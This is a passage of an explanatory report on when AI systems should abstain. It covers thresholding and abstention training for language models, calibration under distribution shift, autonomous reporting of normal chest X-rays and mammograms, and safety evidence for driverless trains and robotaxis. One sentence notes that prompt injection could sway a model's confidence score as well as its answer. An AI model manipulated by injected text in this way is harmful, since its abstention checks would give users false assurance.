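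The guarantee also depends on how developers judge correctness. Dong and Shinnou accepted a TriviaQA answer if a program rated its similarity to the reference answer at 0.6 or higher. Two sentences that differ only in a year can be very similar, so a wrong answer could pass. The bound limits how often answers fail this similarity test, which serves as the specification.

### Training a model to abstain

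In *abstention training*, developers train the model to say "I don't know" itself, instead of applying a threshold outside the model. One method, TruthRL, gives a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected reward for answering is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so under Chow's rule the model should answer when p is above 50%. If the reward for abstaining is 0.5, the break-even point rises to 75%, and if it is −0.5, the point falls to 25%.

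Zhang and colleagues trained three models with each of these rewards. Coverage varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and question set, although it should have changed considerably. For example, Qwen2.5-7B answered 72.7%, 72.7% and 73.9% of the TriviaQA questions as the reward fell from 0.5 to −0.5. A developer who needs a different coverage therefore cannot rely on changing the reward, but can move a threshold instead, which requires no training.

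TruthRL still had a lower average risk than thresholding when both started from the same model and had the same coverage. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues split the risk at coverage c into parts:

r(c) = r₀/c − G(ans) − ((1 − c)/c)·G(dis).

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers every question. G(ans) is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. G(dis) is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong.

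Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong. A threshold withholds 300 answers, of which 240 were wrong, so 160 errors remain among 700 answers, a risk of 22.9%. If training also corrects a net 35 of those 700 answers, 125 errors remain and the risk is 17.9%. This second drop in risk comes from answering more questions correctly, since the model is no better at selecting which answers to withhold.

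The experiments showed the same pattern. With a simple token-based score, 59.5% of withheld answers were wrong, compared with 84.3% for TruthRL. With semantic entropy, the figure was 84.6%, so TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers. Zhang and colleagues then trained the models only for accuracy and added a threshold afterward. They used a *probe*, a small classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether its answer is right. Average risks over the nine combinations were:

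| Abstention method | Its own risk | Threshold on the original model | Threshold after accuracy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, reward 0 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

Each row compares the methods at the same coverage. Thresholding after accuracy training has a small lead over TruthRL, which comes from one model, Qwen3-8B. On the other two models, TruthRL had a slightly lower average risk across its three versions. The two methods are about equally good, and developers can still adjust coverage with thresholding.

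### Deciding before the answer is finished

All these thresholds require a complete answer, and semantic entropy requires ten, so a system can save computing by abstaining earlier. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before attempting a question, whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system. Prompting alone did not produce reliable choices.

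In a comparison of two training methods, language models trained on examples labeled only "solve" or "delegate" kept, on average, about a third of their original performance in mathematics and a fifth in science. Models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct choices, kept almost all of it.

A model can delegate about the right number of questions but still choose the wrong ones. After training on examples with explanations written by a stronger model, Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of mathematics questions and could solve 81.8%. But its choices between solving and delegating were right 79.0% of the time, slightly less often than if it had always chosen to solve. With reinforcement learning, 87.8% of its choices were right.

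Yang and colleagues counted a mathematics question as solvable if at least one of five attempts succeeded. By this measure, a model may be right to choose "solve" and still give the user a wrong answer. Developers who cannot check answers would need a stricter definition.

Models that reason step by step can also abstain partway through. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) use a probe to estimate, after each token, the probability that the final answer will be right. The system stops when the estimate falls below the value of abstaining. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, abstaining is worth 1 − d, so the system is applying Chow's rule at every step.

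On OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 was right 43% of the time without abstention. When it abstained on 90% of the problems, it was right on 91% of the rest, compared with 75% for the best alternative. Out of 1,000 problems, it would then give 91 right answers and 9 wrong ones, instead of 430 right and 570 wrong. In Chow's terms, with each error counted as 1 and each abstention as d, the total loss goes from 570 to 9 + 900d, so abstaining this often reduces the loss only if d is below about 0.62.

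Stopping early can also be a mistake. Suppose abstaining is worth 0.5, and after the next few steps the chance of success will be either 90% or zero, with equal probability. The current chance is 45%, so the rule stops and receives 0.5. If the system waited and abstained only when the chance fell to zero, it would receive 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70 on average. Davidov and colleagues proved that their rule does at least as well as deciding at one fixed point if solutions that look unpromising before that point do not recover by then. Their proofs also assume a perfect estimate of the chance of success, which a probe does not provide.

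### Right once and right every time

A model can be accurate on a single try and still be unreliable over repeated tries. If it is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it has an 89% chance of being right four times in a row. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are in groups of four close variants.

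The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, they averaged 85.8%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92.4%. All five reached 100% on a measure that requires only one success in several tries, so most of their failures were lapses on tasks they could do.

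Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, so the 14% that remains does not estimate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Their result does show that average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model will repeat a success.

An abstaining system can ask a model the same question several times and withhold the answers if they disagree, as systems that use semantic entropy do. But it will accept an error that the model makes every time. Extra reasoning may not remove such errors either. In the exam, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, and more reasoning helped far less there than with text.

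### When new questions differ from the calibration set

The statistical guarantees assume that calibration questions and future questions are *exchangeable*, which means roughly that they come from the same source and their order carries no information. The guarantees also limit only the average risk. Suppose a threshold accepts equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, with error rates of 2%, 8% and 20%. The average is 10%, but people with hard questions face an error rate of 20%. If the mix of accepted questions changes to half hard, a third medium and a sixth easy, the average rises to 13%, although the model has not changed.

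In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) created such a change with ARC-Challenge. They chose thresholds for a target of 10% on an equal mix of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested them on a mix in which half were hard. With one threshold for all questions, Qwen3-4B exceeded 10% in 47% of trials and Llama-3.1-8B in 32%. With a separate threshold for each level of difficulty, neither model exceeded 10% in any trial.

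Salem and colleagues had defined the original difficulty groups by the model's own confidence, which made this result more likely. When they used another model's confidence instead, the single threshold still failed in 31% of trials for Qwen and 36% for Llama, while separate thresholds failed in 2%.

Even when the mix didn't change, the single threshold failed in 11% of trials for Qwen, more than the intended 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set, but the Clopper–Pearson bound already accounts for the set's size. A more likely cause is that they searched 100 thresholds without correcting for multiple comparisons. They also measured risk on a limited test set, where the measured risk of an acceptable threshold can exceed 10% by chance.

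The full method sets thresholds for each group as well as for the whole population, and corrects for the number of groups. It met the target in every trial for Qwen and Llama when the mix stayed the same, but coverage fell from 85% to 48% for Qwen and from 70% to 48% for Llama. For Gemma-3-4B, whose confidence scores were less informative, coverage fell from 29% to 8%. The method protects only groups that developers define in advance and can recognize when a question arrives.

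Developers can also cause a shift. When Salem and colleagues changed the prompt so that Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, 20.3% of the answers that passed the old threshold were wrong, twice the target rate. A new threshold reduced the error rate to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%. Recalibration requires new questions with known answers, and 25 were too few to support a 10% limit even if the model answered all of them correctly.

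Sometimes nobody has suitable calibration data. Lawal and colleagues tested 12 methods that predict a range for an engineering measurement, such as the strength of concrete. The ranges were meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. When the test cases lay outside the training conditions, for example because the concrete was older than any in the training data, the 11 methods that always gave a range captured the true value only 40% to 75% of the time on average. The twelfth method abstained on 85% of such cases. Overall, its ranges contained the true value in close to 95% of the cases it answered, but on the concrete data it answered very few cases and was right on only 67% of them.

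The guarantees do not cover attackers either, because attackers choose which questions to send. Self-verification and repeated sampling do not help if an attacker finds a question to which the model confidently gives the same wrong answer each time. If the attacker can also add text to the model's input, as in prompt injection, that text may influence the confidence score as well as the answer.

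## Medical scans reported without a radiologist

Radiologists spend much of their time on scans that show nothing wrong. Vara, a company that sells software for reading mammograms, says about 97% of screening mammograms (breast X-rays of women without symptoms) are normal. Radiologists are also scarce. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) puts the UK shortfall at 30% and estimates that 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report.

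Some companies want software to report the clearly normal scans by itself. The software scores each scan by how suspicious it looks. If the score is below a threshold, the software issues a normal report and no radiologist looks at the scan. Radiologists read all the others. Coverage is the share of scans that the software clears. Since it never reports a disease without a radiologist, the only errors it can make alone are misses. Nobody has a complete specification of a normal chest or breast, so the case for letting the software work alone depends on measured error rates.

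### Sensitivity, specificity and negative predictive value

*Sensitivity* is the share of abnormal scans that the software flags as abnormal. *Specificity* is the share of normal scans that it recognizes as normal. *Negative predictive value*, or NPV, is the share of the scans it calls normal that really are normal, so it is the software's selective accuracy. If a share π of all scans is abnormal,

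coverage = (1 − π)·specificity + π·(1 − sensitivity),

NPV = (1 − π)·specificity / coverage.

Suppose software with 99% sensitivity and 30% specificity processes 10,000 scans from a hospital, where many patients are ill, and 10,000 from a screening program, where few are.

| | Hospital, 4,000 abnormal | Screening, 500 abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal scans cleared | 1,800 | 2,850 |
| Abnormal scans cleared (misses) | 40 | 5 |
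| Coverage | 18.4% | 28.6% |
| NPV | 97.8% | 99.8% |

The software is the same in both columns, so an NPV measured in a screening program cannot support a claim about a hospital.

Where disease is rare, poor software can also have an excellent NPV. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies, including one of about a million chest X-rays in India. By their calculation, the software in that study cleared 99.8% of the scans and was wrong on 0.1% of those. But it missed a third of the abnormal scans (1,011 of 3,033). A program that called every scan normal would have been wrong on 0.3%.

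### Chest X-rays

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, was the first product to receive European certification for reporting normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. In 2023, Louis Plesner, a doctor at Herlev and Gentofte Hospital in Copenhagen, and colleagues published a test of the product on past scans of 1,529 patients at four hospitals. ChestLink flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal scans, a sensitivity of 99.1%, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*. It also correctly cleared 120 of the 429 normal scans (28%), or 7.8% of all scans.

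ChestLink therefore cleared 130 scans, of which 10, or one in 13, were abnormal. Only one of the 10 had a critical finding, a faint sign of pneumonia. The radiologists' original reports had a sensitivity of 72.3%, but the researchers warned against comparing this with ChestLink's sensitivity. Radiologists also have to avoid false alarms, and their specificity was 91.8%. Moreover, most of the findings missing from their reports were unremarkable, and these hospitals do not routinely report such findings.

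In a second study, *Using AI to identify unremarkable chest radiographs for automatic reporting*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2024) counted scans with only unremarkable findings as normal. They tested software from the company Annalise on 1,961 patients' scans, 730 of which were unremarkable. With the threshold set for a sensitivity of at least 98%, the software correctly cleared between 24.5% and 52.7% of the unremarkable scans. The higher figure is slightly less than 20% of all scans, because most scans had remarkable findings.

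Plesner and colleagues also compared how harmful the software's misses and the original reports' misses could be. The reports had called 158 of the 1,231 remarkable scans unremarkable, a sensitivity of 87.2%. They set the software's threshold so that it also missed 158, and a chest radiologist graded each miss without knowing whether it came from the software or a report. The radiologist graded 78 of the software's misses as clinically significant or critical, compared with 58 of the reports' misses.

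Plesner's explanation, quoted in RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), is that radiologists take the patient's clinical situation into account and the software does not. Software that only matches a radiologist's sensitivity would therefore lower the standard of care. In this study, the software needed a sensitivity of about 95.4% to bring critical misses down to the level in the radiologists' reports. When set to 98% sensitivity, but not at 99%, it missed one patient's tumor, which resembled a harmless thickening of the lung's lining. The radiologist had referred that patient for a CT scan, a more detailed three-dimensional X-ray.

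Results also depend on which findings count as abnormal. Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, had three chest radiologists sort 1,670 Dutch scans into five categories, from normal to critical. At a cautious threshold, software from the company Lunit cleared 314 scans:

| What the radiologists saw | Scans cleared, cautious threshold | Scans cleared, default threshold |
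|---|---|---|
| Normal | 254 | 442 |
| Clinically irrelevant finding | 45 | 202 |
| Clinically relevant finding | 11 | 81 |
| Urgent finding | 4 | 28 |
| Critical finding | 0 | 0 |

The negative predictive value at the cautious threshold was 81% counting every finding, 94% excluding irrelevant findings, and 98% counting only urgent and critical ones. A buyer who sees only the 98% could overestimate how many of the cleared scans were free of disease.

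The table also shows that the scans added by increasing coverage were more likely to have urgent findings. Moving to the default threshold cleared another 439 scans, of which 24 (5.5%) had urgent findings, compared with 1.3% of the original 314. An average over all 753 cleared scans would understate the risk in the additional ones.

One of the four urgent misses was a mass near the root of the lung. Lunit's software scores ten kinds of abnormality, and Schalekamp and colleagues suspect that this mass was none of them. They had defined a scan as normal if it scored low on all ten, although Lunit had not designed the software to identify normal scans.

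### What to divide the misses by

*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a *silent trial* of a later version of Annalise's software, in which the software processed real patients' scans but its results were not used in their care. The trial covered 63,083 scans from five British National Health Service hospital sites over 12 months. The software classified 50,661 scans (80%) as abnormal and 12,422 (20%) as normal. Its sensitivity was 97%, its specificity 35% and its NPV 94%.

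An NPV of 94% means that radiologists' reports disagreed with about 750 of the software's normal results. Many of these disagreements came from mistakes by a language program that had sorted the reports into normal and abnormal. After excluding 412 such mistakes, experts judged that the software had missed something clinically significant on 31 scans.

The 31 misses amount to 0.25%, or one in 400, of the 12,422 scans that the software would have reported alone. Storey and colleagues get 0.05%, or about one in 2,000, because they divide by all 63,083 scans, including the 50,661 that the software flagged and radiologists would still read.

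An assurance case needs the rate of 0.25%, because it is the risk to a patient whose scan no radiologist reads. Dividing the misses by all scans also makes a system look safer when it clears fewer scans. If the software had cleared only 620 scans and made the same 31 misses, one in 20 of its reports would have been wrong, but the rate over all scans would still have been 0.05%. The lower rate is useful for estimating total harm. At that rate, a health service that takes a million chest X-rays a year should expect about 490 significant misses.

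Different denominators can also reverse a comparison between products. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a British test in which ChestLink cleared about 12% of 82,761 scans. There were 15 clinically significant disagreements, or 0.15% of the cleared scans. The comparable figure for Annalise is 0.25%. Using Annalise's 0.05% figure, which has a different denominator, would make ChestLink look three times as bad. The two tests used different patients and reviewers, so they do not establish that ChestLink is safer.

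The coverage figures have the same problem. In their table of scans sorted automatically, Vasilev and colleagues list 28% for Plesner's 2023 study and 53% for Schalekamp's. These are shares of normal scans, but other entries in the table are shares of all scans. As shares of all scans, the two figures would be 8.5% and 18.8%, so the review's average of 42.3% is unreliable. Vasilev and colleagues work for Moscow's health department, which ran one of the most favorable studies. They conclude that the technology is ready for clinical use, although they rate the certainty of the evidence as low.

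The 0.25% miss rate is based on only 31 misses among 12,422 scans. The previous section's method for bounding an error rate shows only that the true rate is below about 0.34%, and only for hospitals like these five.

### Two thresholds for mammograms

In Germany's breast screening program, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, a conference of radiologists decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

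Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, proposed a design called *decision referral*. The software classifies scans scoring below a lower threshold as normal and those scoring above an upper threshold as suspicious, and refers the rest to the radiologist without an opinion. In practice, the radiologist also reads the suspicious scans, and the software warns the radiologist only after they have called one of these scans normal. This *safety net* lets radiologists form their own opinion first.

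The researchers simulated the design on past scans from two screening sites that had supplied no training data, with 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal scans. They set the lower threshold to give the software a chosen sensitivity on a separate set of scans. In the last four rows, the upper threshold stays the same:

| Who decides | Scans correctly cleared by software | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
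| One radiologist | – | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Software alone | 91.3% | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Both, lower threshold at 95% | 73.8% | 88.3% | 95.2% |
| Both, lower threshold at 97% | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| Both, lower threshold at 98% | 53.1% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| Both, lower threshold at 99% | 44.5% | 91.0% | 93.3% |

The software was worse than a radiologist when it decided every case, but it improved their combined result when it decided only the cases where it was most confident. Raghu and colleagues had found the same with photographs of the eye. As the software clears fewer mammograms, the software and radiologist together find more cancers but raise more false alarms.

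The simulation assumed that radiologists accept every confident decision the software makes. It also included only cancers that screening had detected. Any cancer that both radiologists had overlooked was therefore absent from the data, and two radiologists together would score 100% by definition. Vara funded the study and employed several of its authors.

### The PRAIM study

Vara's software was then used in PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, report that radiologists using the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for those not using it, and recalled slightly fewer women. The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

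Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the software, and some preferred to use it for scans it had already tagged as normal. The women whose scans were read with the software therefore differed from those whose scans were read without it, and the researchers had to change their planned analysis to correct for this. More than half of the additional cancers were early growths confined to the milk ducts, some of which might never have harmed the women.

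The software tagged 262,055 scans (56.7%) as normal, but radiologists still read them all and found 45 cancers among them. The 45 cancers were:

- 0.010% of all the women screened, the figure in the published results
- 0.017% of the women whose scans the software tagged as normal, or about one in 5,800
- 1.6% of the 2,881 women in whom screening found cancer

These are minimum figures, because they include only cancers that a radiologist noticed. Radiologists who used the software found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 scans with a normal tag, while those who did not use it found 2.3. The difference could be due to chance, to differences between the women, or to the tag making radiologists look less carefully. Radiologists using the software spent a median of 16 seconds on a scan tagged normal and 30 seconds on one without a tag or warning.

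Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged scans. The software group would have missed the 20 cancers its radiologists found in them. Its detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the control group's, instead of 17.6% higher, and its recalls 15% lower. The higher detection rate depends on the safety net, because a program that let the software clear scans without it would miss the 20 cancers and not gain the 204.

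*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a retrospective Norwegian study that proposed having radiologists read only the scans that software rates as high-risk. This would cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had detected.

### Permission to report alone

In 2018, US regulators authorized a system that diagnoses diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, by itself. On September 2, 2026, Vara (2026) announced that its software had received European certification to report screening mammograms as normal without a radiologist, the first such certification in breast imaging. The certificate covers organized screening programs, and at least one radiologist must read every scan that the software does not clear. It places the software in Class IIb, which MedTech Dive describes as medium to high risk.

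Vara's announcement gives no maximum for the share of scans that the software may report alone. The share depends on each site's threshold and on national guidelines. The nearest published estimate is PRAIM's 56.7%. Vara's *Autonomous AI for European Breast Screening* advertises "80% of normal cases pre-reported", which describes help for radiologists, not a limit on autonomous reporting.

Vara cites PRAIM as important evidence for its certificate. As The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out, PRAIM tested software that supported radiologists rather than replacing them. PRAIM's only figures for autonomous use come from the calculation about unread scans. Vara has not named the independent organization that assessed the product. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a review of research from 2015 to 2025,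 supports using AI as a second reader but concludes that nobody has produced the evidence needed to let it replace radiologists.

In Sweden's MASAI trial, the best-known randomized trial of AI in breast screening, at least one radiologist read every scan, so it is evidence for replacing the second reader but does not show what happens without any reader. Software sorted the scans by risk, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. One radiologist read those at low or intermediate risk and two read those at high risk, with the software's findings as support. About 90% of scans went to a single radiologist, and the reading workload fell by 44.3%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports that this method detected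 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without software.

### Watching each site's threshold

The same threshold can have different effects at different sites because scanners and patients differ. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined studies of software working alone. It measured accuracy as the chance that a scan with cancer scores higher than one without. The average was about 0.89, but the expected range in a new setting was 0.73 to 0.96. The review concludes that no screening program should rely on the average without testing the software locally.

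Vara uses a runtime monitor called ATMON to detect faults. It sets a threshold for each site and then tracks changes in the scanners, the state of the software, daily performance signals, and the rates of cancer detection and recall. If these move outside defined limits, the site goes back to having radiologists read every scan. Vara runs the monitor itself and discusses the findings with its customers in review sessions. When Vara announced the certificate, it did not give the limits or say how quickly the monitor detects a fault.

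Some faults should be easy to detect. Suppose a site screens 480 women a week and the software normally clears 57% of the scans. Chance typically moves this share by two or three percentage points from week to week. If a new scanner raised the share to 65%, the monitor could detect the change within a week or so, without anyone needing to know which women had cancer.

An increase in missed cancers is much harder to detect. A typical PRAIM site screened roughly 24,000 women a year, so the software would clear about 13,600 scans. At PRAIM's rate, two or three of these would contain a cancer that a radiologist could have found. If a fault doubled the rate, there would be about five, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Pooling data from many sites would give larger numbers, but a pooled rate can look normal while one site is failing. When no radiologist reads the cleared scans, nobody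 sees these cancers at the time of screening.

### Misses that nobody has found yet

Critics object that studies measure misses against an imperfect standard. In the British silent trial, the standard was the radiologist's report, so an abnormality that both the radiologist and the software overlooked counted as a correct result. Expert panels help, but their members sometimes disagree. Of the four "urgent" findings that Lunit's software missed, all three radiologists had agreed on only one. Another was a harmless lymph node, identified on earlier and later CT scans.

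In mammography, researchers can wait to see which women develop cancer before their next screening. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence* compares studies that counted only cancers found at screening with studies that followed women for one or two years. The share of women with cancer was 0.64% to 0.71% in the first group and 0.71% to 1.22% in the second. The PRAIM researchers expect to need two to three years of follow-up, and screening programs can now buy the autonomous version before those results exist.

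Supporters of reporting scans without a radiologist reply that radiologists miss cancers too. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women whose cancers appeared between screenings, and found visible signs of cancer in 37 of them (31.1%). This supports comparing software with actual radiologists instead of with perfection, but it does not show that the software would have flagged those 37 women's mammograms.

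Nash and colleagues, a group of British clinicians, propose having radiologists read a random sample of the scans that software has cleared. This is practical for chest X-rays. If auditors found no significant misses in 1,200 cleared scans, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the miss rate was below 0.25%. To support PRAIM's rate of 0.017% in the same way, they would have to read about 17,500 cleared mammograms, more than a typical site would produce in a year. The auditors would also miss some cancers.

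### Responsibility for a normal report

In the UK, a human operator must sign off every radiology report, so Nash and colleagues conclude that the law currently prohibits autonomous reporting. Responsibility for a missed abnormality is also unclear. The instructions for most radiology software make the professional who uses it responsible for the decisions, which makes little sense if no professional saw the scan. Some people would hold the manufacturer liable and others the hospital. Nash and colleagues want regulators and professional bodies to settle who is responsible and agree on a definition of "normal" before anyone deploys the software, though they expect courts will have to decide some questions.

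A report can also recommend further tests. A lifelong smoker who has a cough and is losing weight may need a CT scan even if the chest X-ray is normal. Software that receives only the image cannot recommend that scan, because it lacks the patient's history and symptoms. Nash and colleagues propose a workflow in which the patient's doctor can request a radiologist's opinion, which helps if the doctor recognizes the need for one.

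Patients may object as well. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported using AI in radiology, but only 5% supported autonomous AI. UK data-protection law also gives people a right to opt out of significant decisions made entirely by software, so hospitals would still need people to report scans for patients who opt out.

### The scans left for radiologists

Clearing normal scans automatically saves a smaller share of reading time than the share of scans cleared, because normal scans are quicker to read. In PRAIM's software group, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on a scan tagged normal and 67 seconds on the rest. Removing the tagged scans, 59% of that group's total, would have saved about 46% of the reading time.

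The remaining scans would also be harder to read. Nash and colleagues warn that radiologists who see mostly difficult cases may tire and make more mistakes. They may also lose their sense of what a normal scan looks like, and trainees would have fewer chances to learn it. Nash and colleagues suggest more breaks, collections of normal scans for teaching, and mixing some cleared scans back into radiologists' lists. Reading those cleared scans would use up part of the time saved, although the same readings could serve as the audit.

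Vasilev and colleagues expect the opposite effect, arguing that long runs of normal scans make radiologists more likely to overlook an abnormal one. Removing the normal scans in PRAIM would have raised the cancer rate among the remaining scans from 6 to 14 per 1,000, which might keep radiologists more alert. PRAIM's results cannot settle the disagreement, because its radiologists still read the normal scans.

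## Driverless trains and cars

Software that is unsure about a scan can leave it in a radiologist's queue. A vehicle that cannot decide what to do is still on the track or in the road, so its designers also have to give it a safe way to wait for help. Metro trains, robotaxis and cars with driver assistance deal with this problem differently:

| | Driverless metro | Waymo robotaxi | Tesla FSD (Supervised) |
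|---|---|---|---|
| Where it works | Closed track | Mapped streets in some US cities | Most roads, in countries that allow it |
| How it makes safety decisions | Explicit rules | Mostly learned | Learned |
| If it cannot continue | It brakes and waits for staff | It stops and asks remote staff | The driver has to take over |
| Main safety evidence | Proofs and failure calculations | Crash rates without a driver | Crash rates with a driver supervising |

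### Keeping trains apart

Railways traditionally divide the track into sections called *blocks* and let only one train into each at a time. In a common design, a weak current runs through the rails of an empty block and holds an electrical switch closed. A train's wheels connect the two rails and divert the current, so the switch opens and the signal behind the train turns red. A broken wire also opens the switch. Most faults therefore make an empty block look occupied (a false alarm), and few hide a train (a miss).

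Many newer driverless metros use *moving blocks*. Each train works out its position from wheel sensors and markers on the track, and reports it by radio. A central computer tells each train how far it may go, which is at most to the rear of the train ahead, minus a safety margin. A computer on board keeps checking that the train could still stop in time. At speed v, with a reaction time t and a guaranteed braking rate b, the stopping distance is

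s = v·t + v² / 2b.

At 20 meters per second (72 km/h), with a reaction time of 2 seconds and braking of 0.8 m/s², the train needs 290 meters to stop: 40 during the reaction time and 250 while braking. If less than that remains, the computer, acting as a runtime monitor, applies the emergency brakes regardless of what the separate driving software is doing. It also stops the train if radio contact fails. The train behind stops as well, because its permission to proceed ends short of the stopped train.

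Assessors typically certify this protection to Safety Integrity Level 4, the strictest level in the railway standards. Each safety function must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years of continuous operation. Because nobody can test a system for that long, engineers calculate how often the hardware will fail, install several computers that check one another, and develop the software by strict methods. For line 14 of the Paris Metro, which opened in 1998, the developers proved that the safety-critical software met its formal specification.

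Signaling systems can still contain mistakes. In March 2019, two trains collided in Hong Kong during overnight tests of a new signaling system. The operator's investigation found that a backup computer had taken over without the data it needed to keep two trains out of the same crossing.

The rules can be simple because the operator controls what happens on the track. Tunnels, fences and platform doors keep people out, and the same central computer controls every train. The protection system needs the trains' positions and speeds, but it never has to recognize a pedestrian. A city cannot close its streets in this way, so developers of driverless cars rely on learned models to recognize what is around the car.

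### Two kinds of automated car

The engineering body SAE International classifies driving automation by who is responsible for what. At Level 2, the system steers, accelerates and brakes, but a person must watch the road and be ready to take over at all times. At Level 4, the system does all the driving under certain conditions without supervision. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a safety institute funded by US insurers, reports that Level 3 cars, which may call on a person in the driver's seat to take over, are very rare. Level 5 cars, which could drive under all conditions, do not exist.

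Waymo's robotaxis are at Level 4. The company opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since added other cities one at a time. The cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system that drives on highways and city streets. Its neural network learned by imitating good human drivers. In *Article 39*, an application for European approval, Tesla argues that a system trained this way does not fit regulations written for deterministic systems, and asks for exemptions. By July 2026, regulators in five European countries had approved FSD.

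Tesla's FSD can operate in a wider domain than Waymo's cars because it relies on a human driver. Tesla does not have to show that FSD can handle every road by itself, because the driver is responsible for noticing when it can't. Waymo's cars have no driver, so Waymo has to restrict where they go.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its published figures imply the following counts:

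| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals come from an exact Poisson calculation, the standard method for counts of rare events. The calculation treats the human rates as known, which has little effect on the intervals because those rates come from billions of miles of driving. The interval for serious injuries is the widest because Waymo had only three such crashes.

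The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, while human drivers would have had 169. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so these 88 include crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo from behind.

IIHS independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers for 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not real crashes, then counted the remaining crashes that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% reduction. With 64 crashes, the 95% interval for the reduction is about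 60% to 76%. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

The two comparisons agree less closely in individual cities. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The comparisons measure different outcomes over different periods, and Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to have more crashes.

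### Choosing a fair comparison

The choice of which human drivers to use for comparison can change the result considerably. In the areas Waymo serves, human drivers' rate of injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix. A robotaxi company that operated only in Phoenix could seem much safer than human drivers if it compared its own rate with San Francisco's.

A crash rate also depends on whether the count is of crashes or of vehicles in crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles but one vehicle in a crash per 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts every crash that one of its cars has, so its rate should be compared with the human rate for vehicles in crashes. According to Waymo, the US has 3.3 vehicles in crashes per million miles but 1.9 crashes. Comparing robotaxis with the lower figure would make them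 look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

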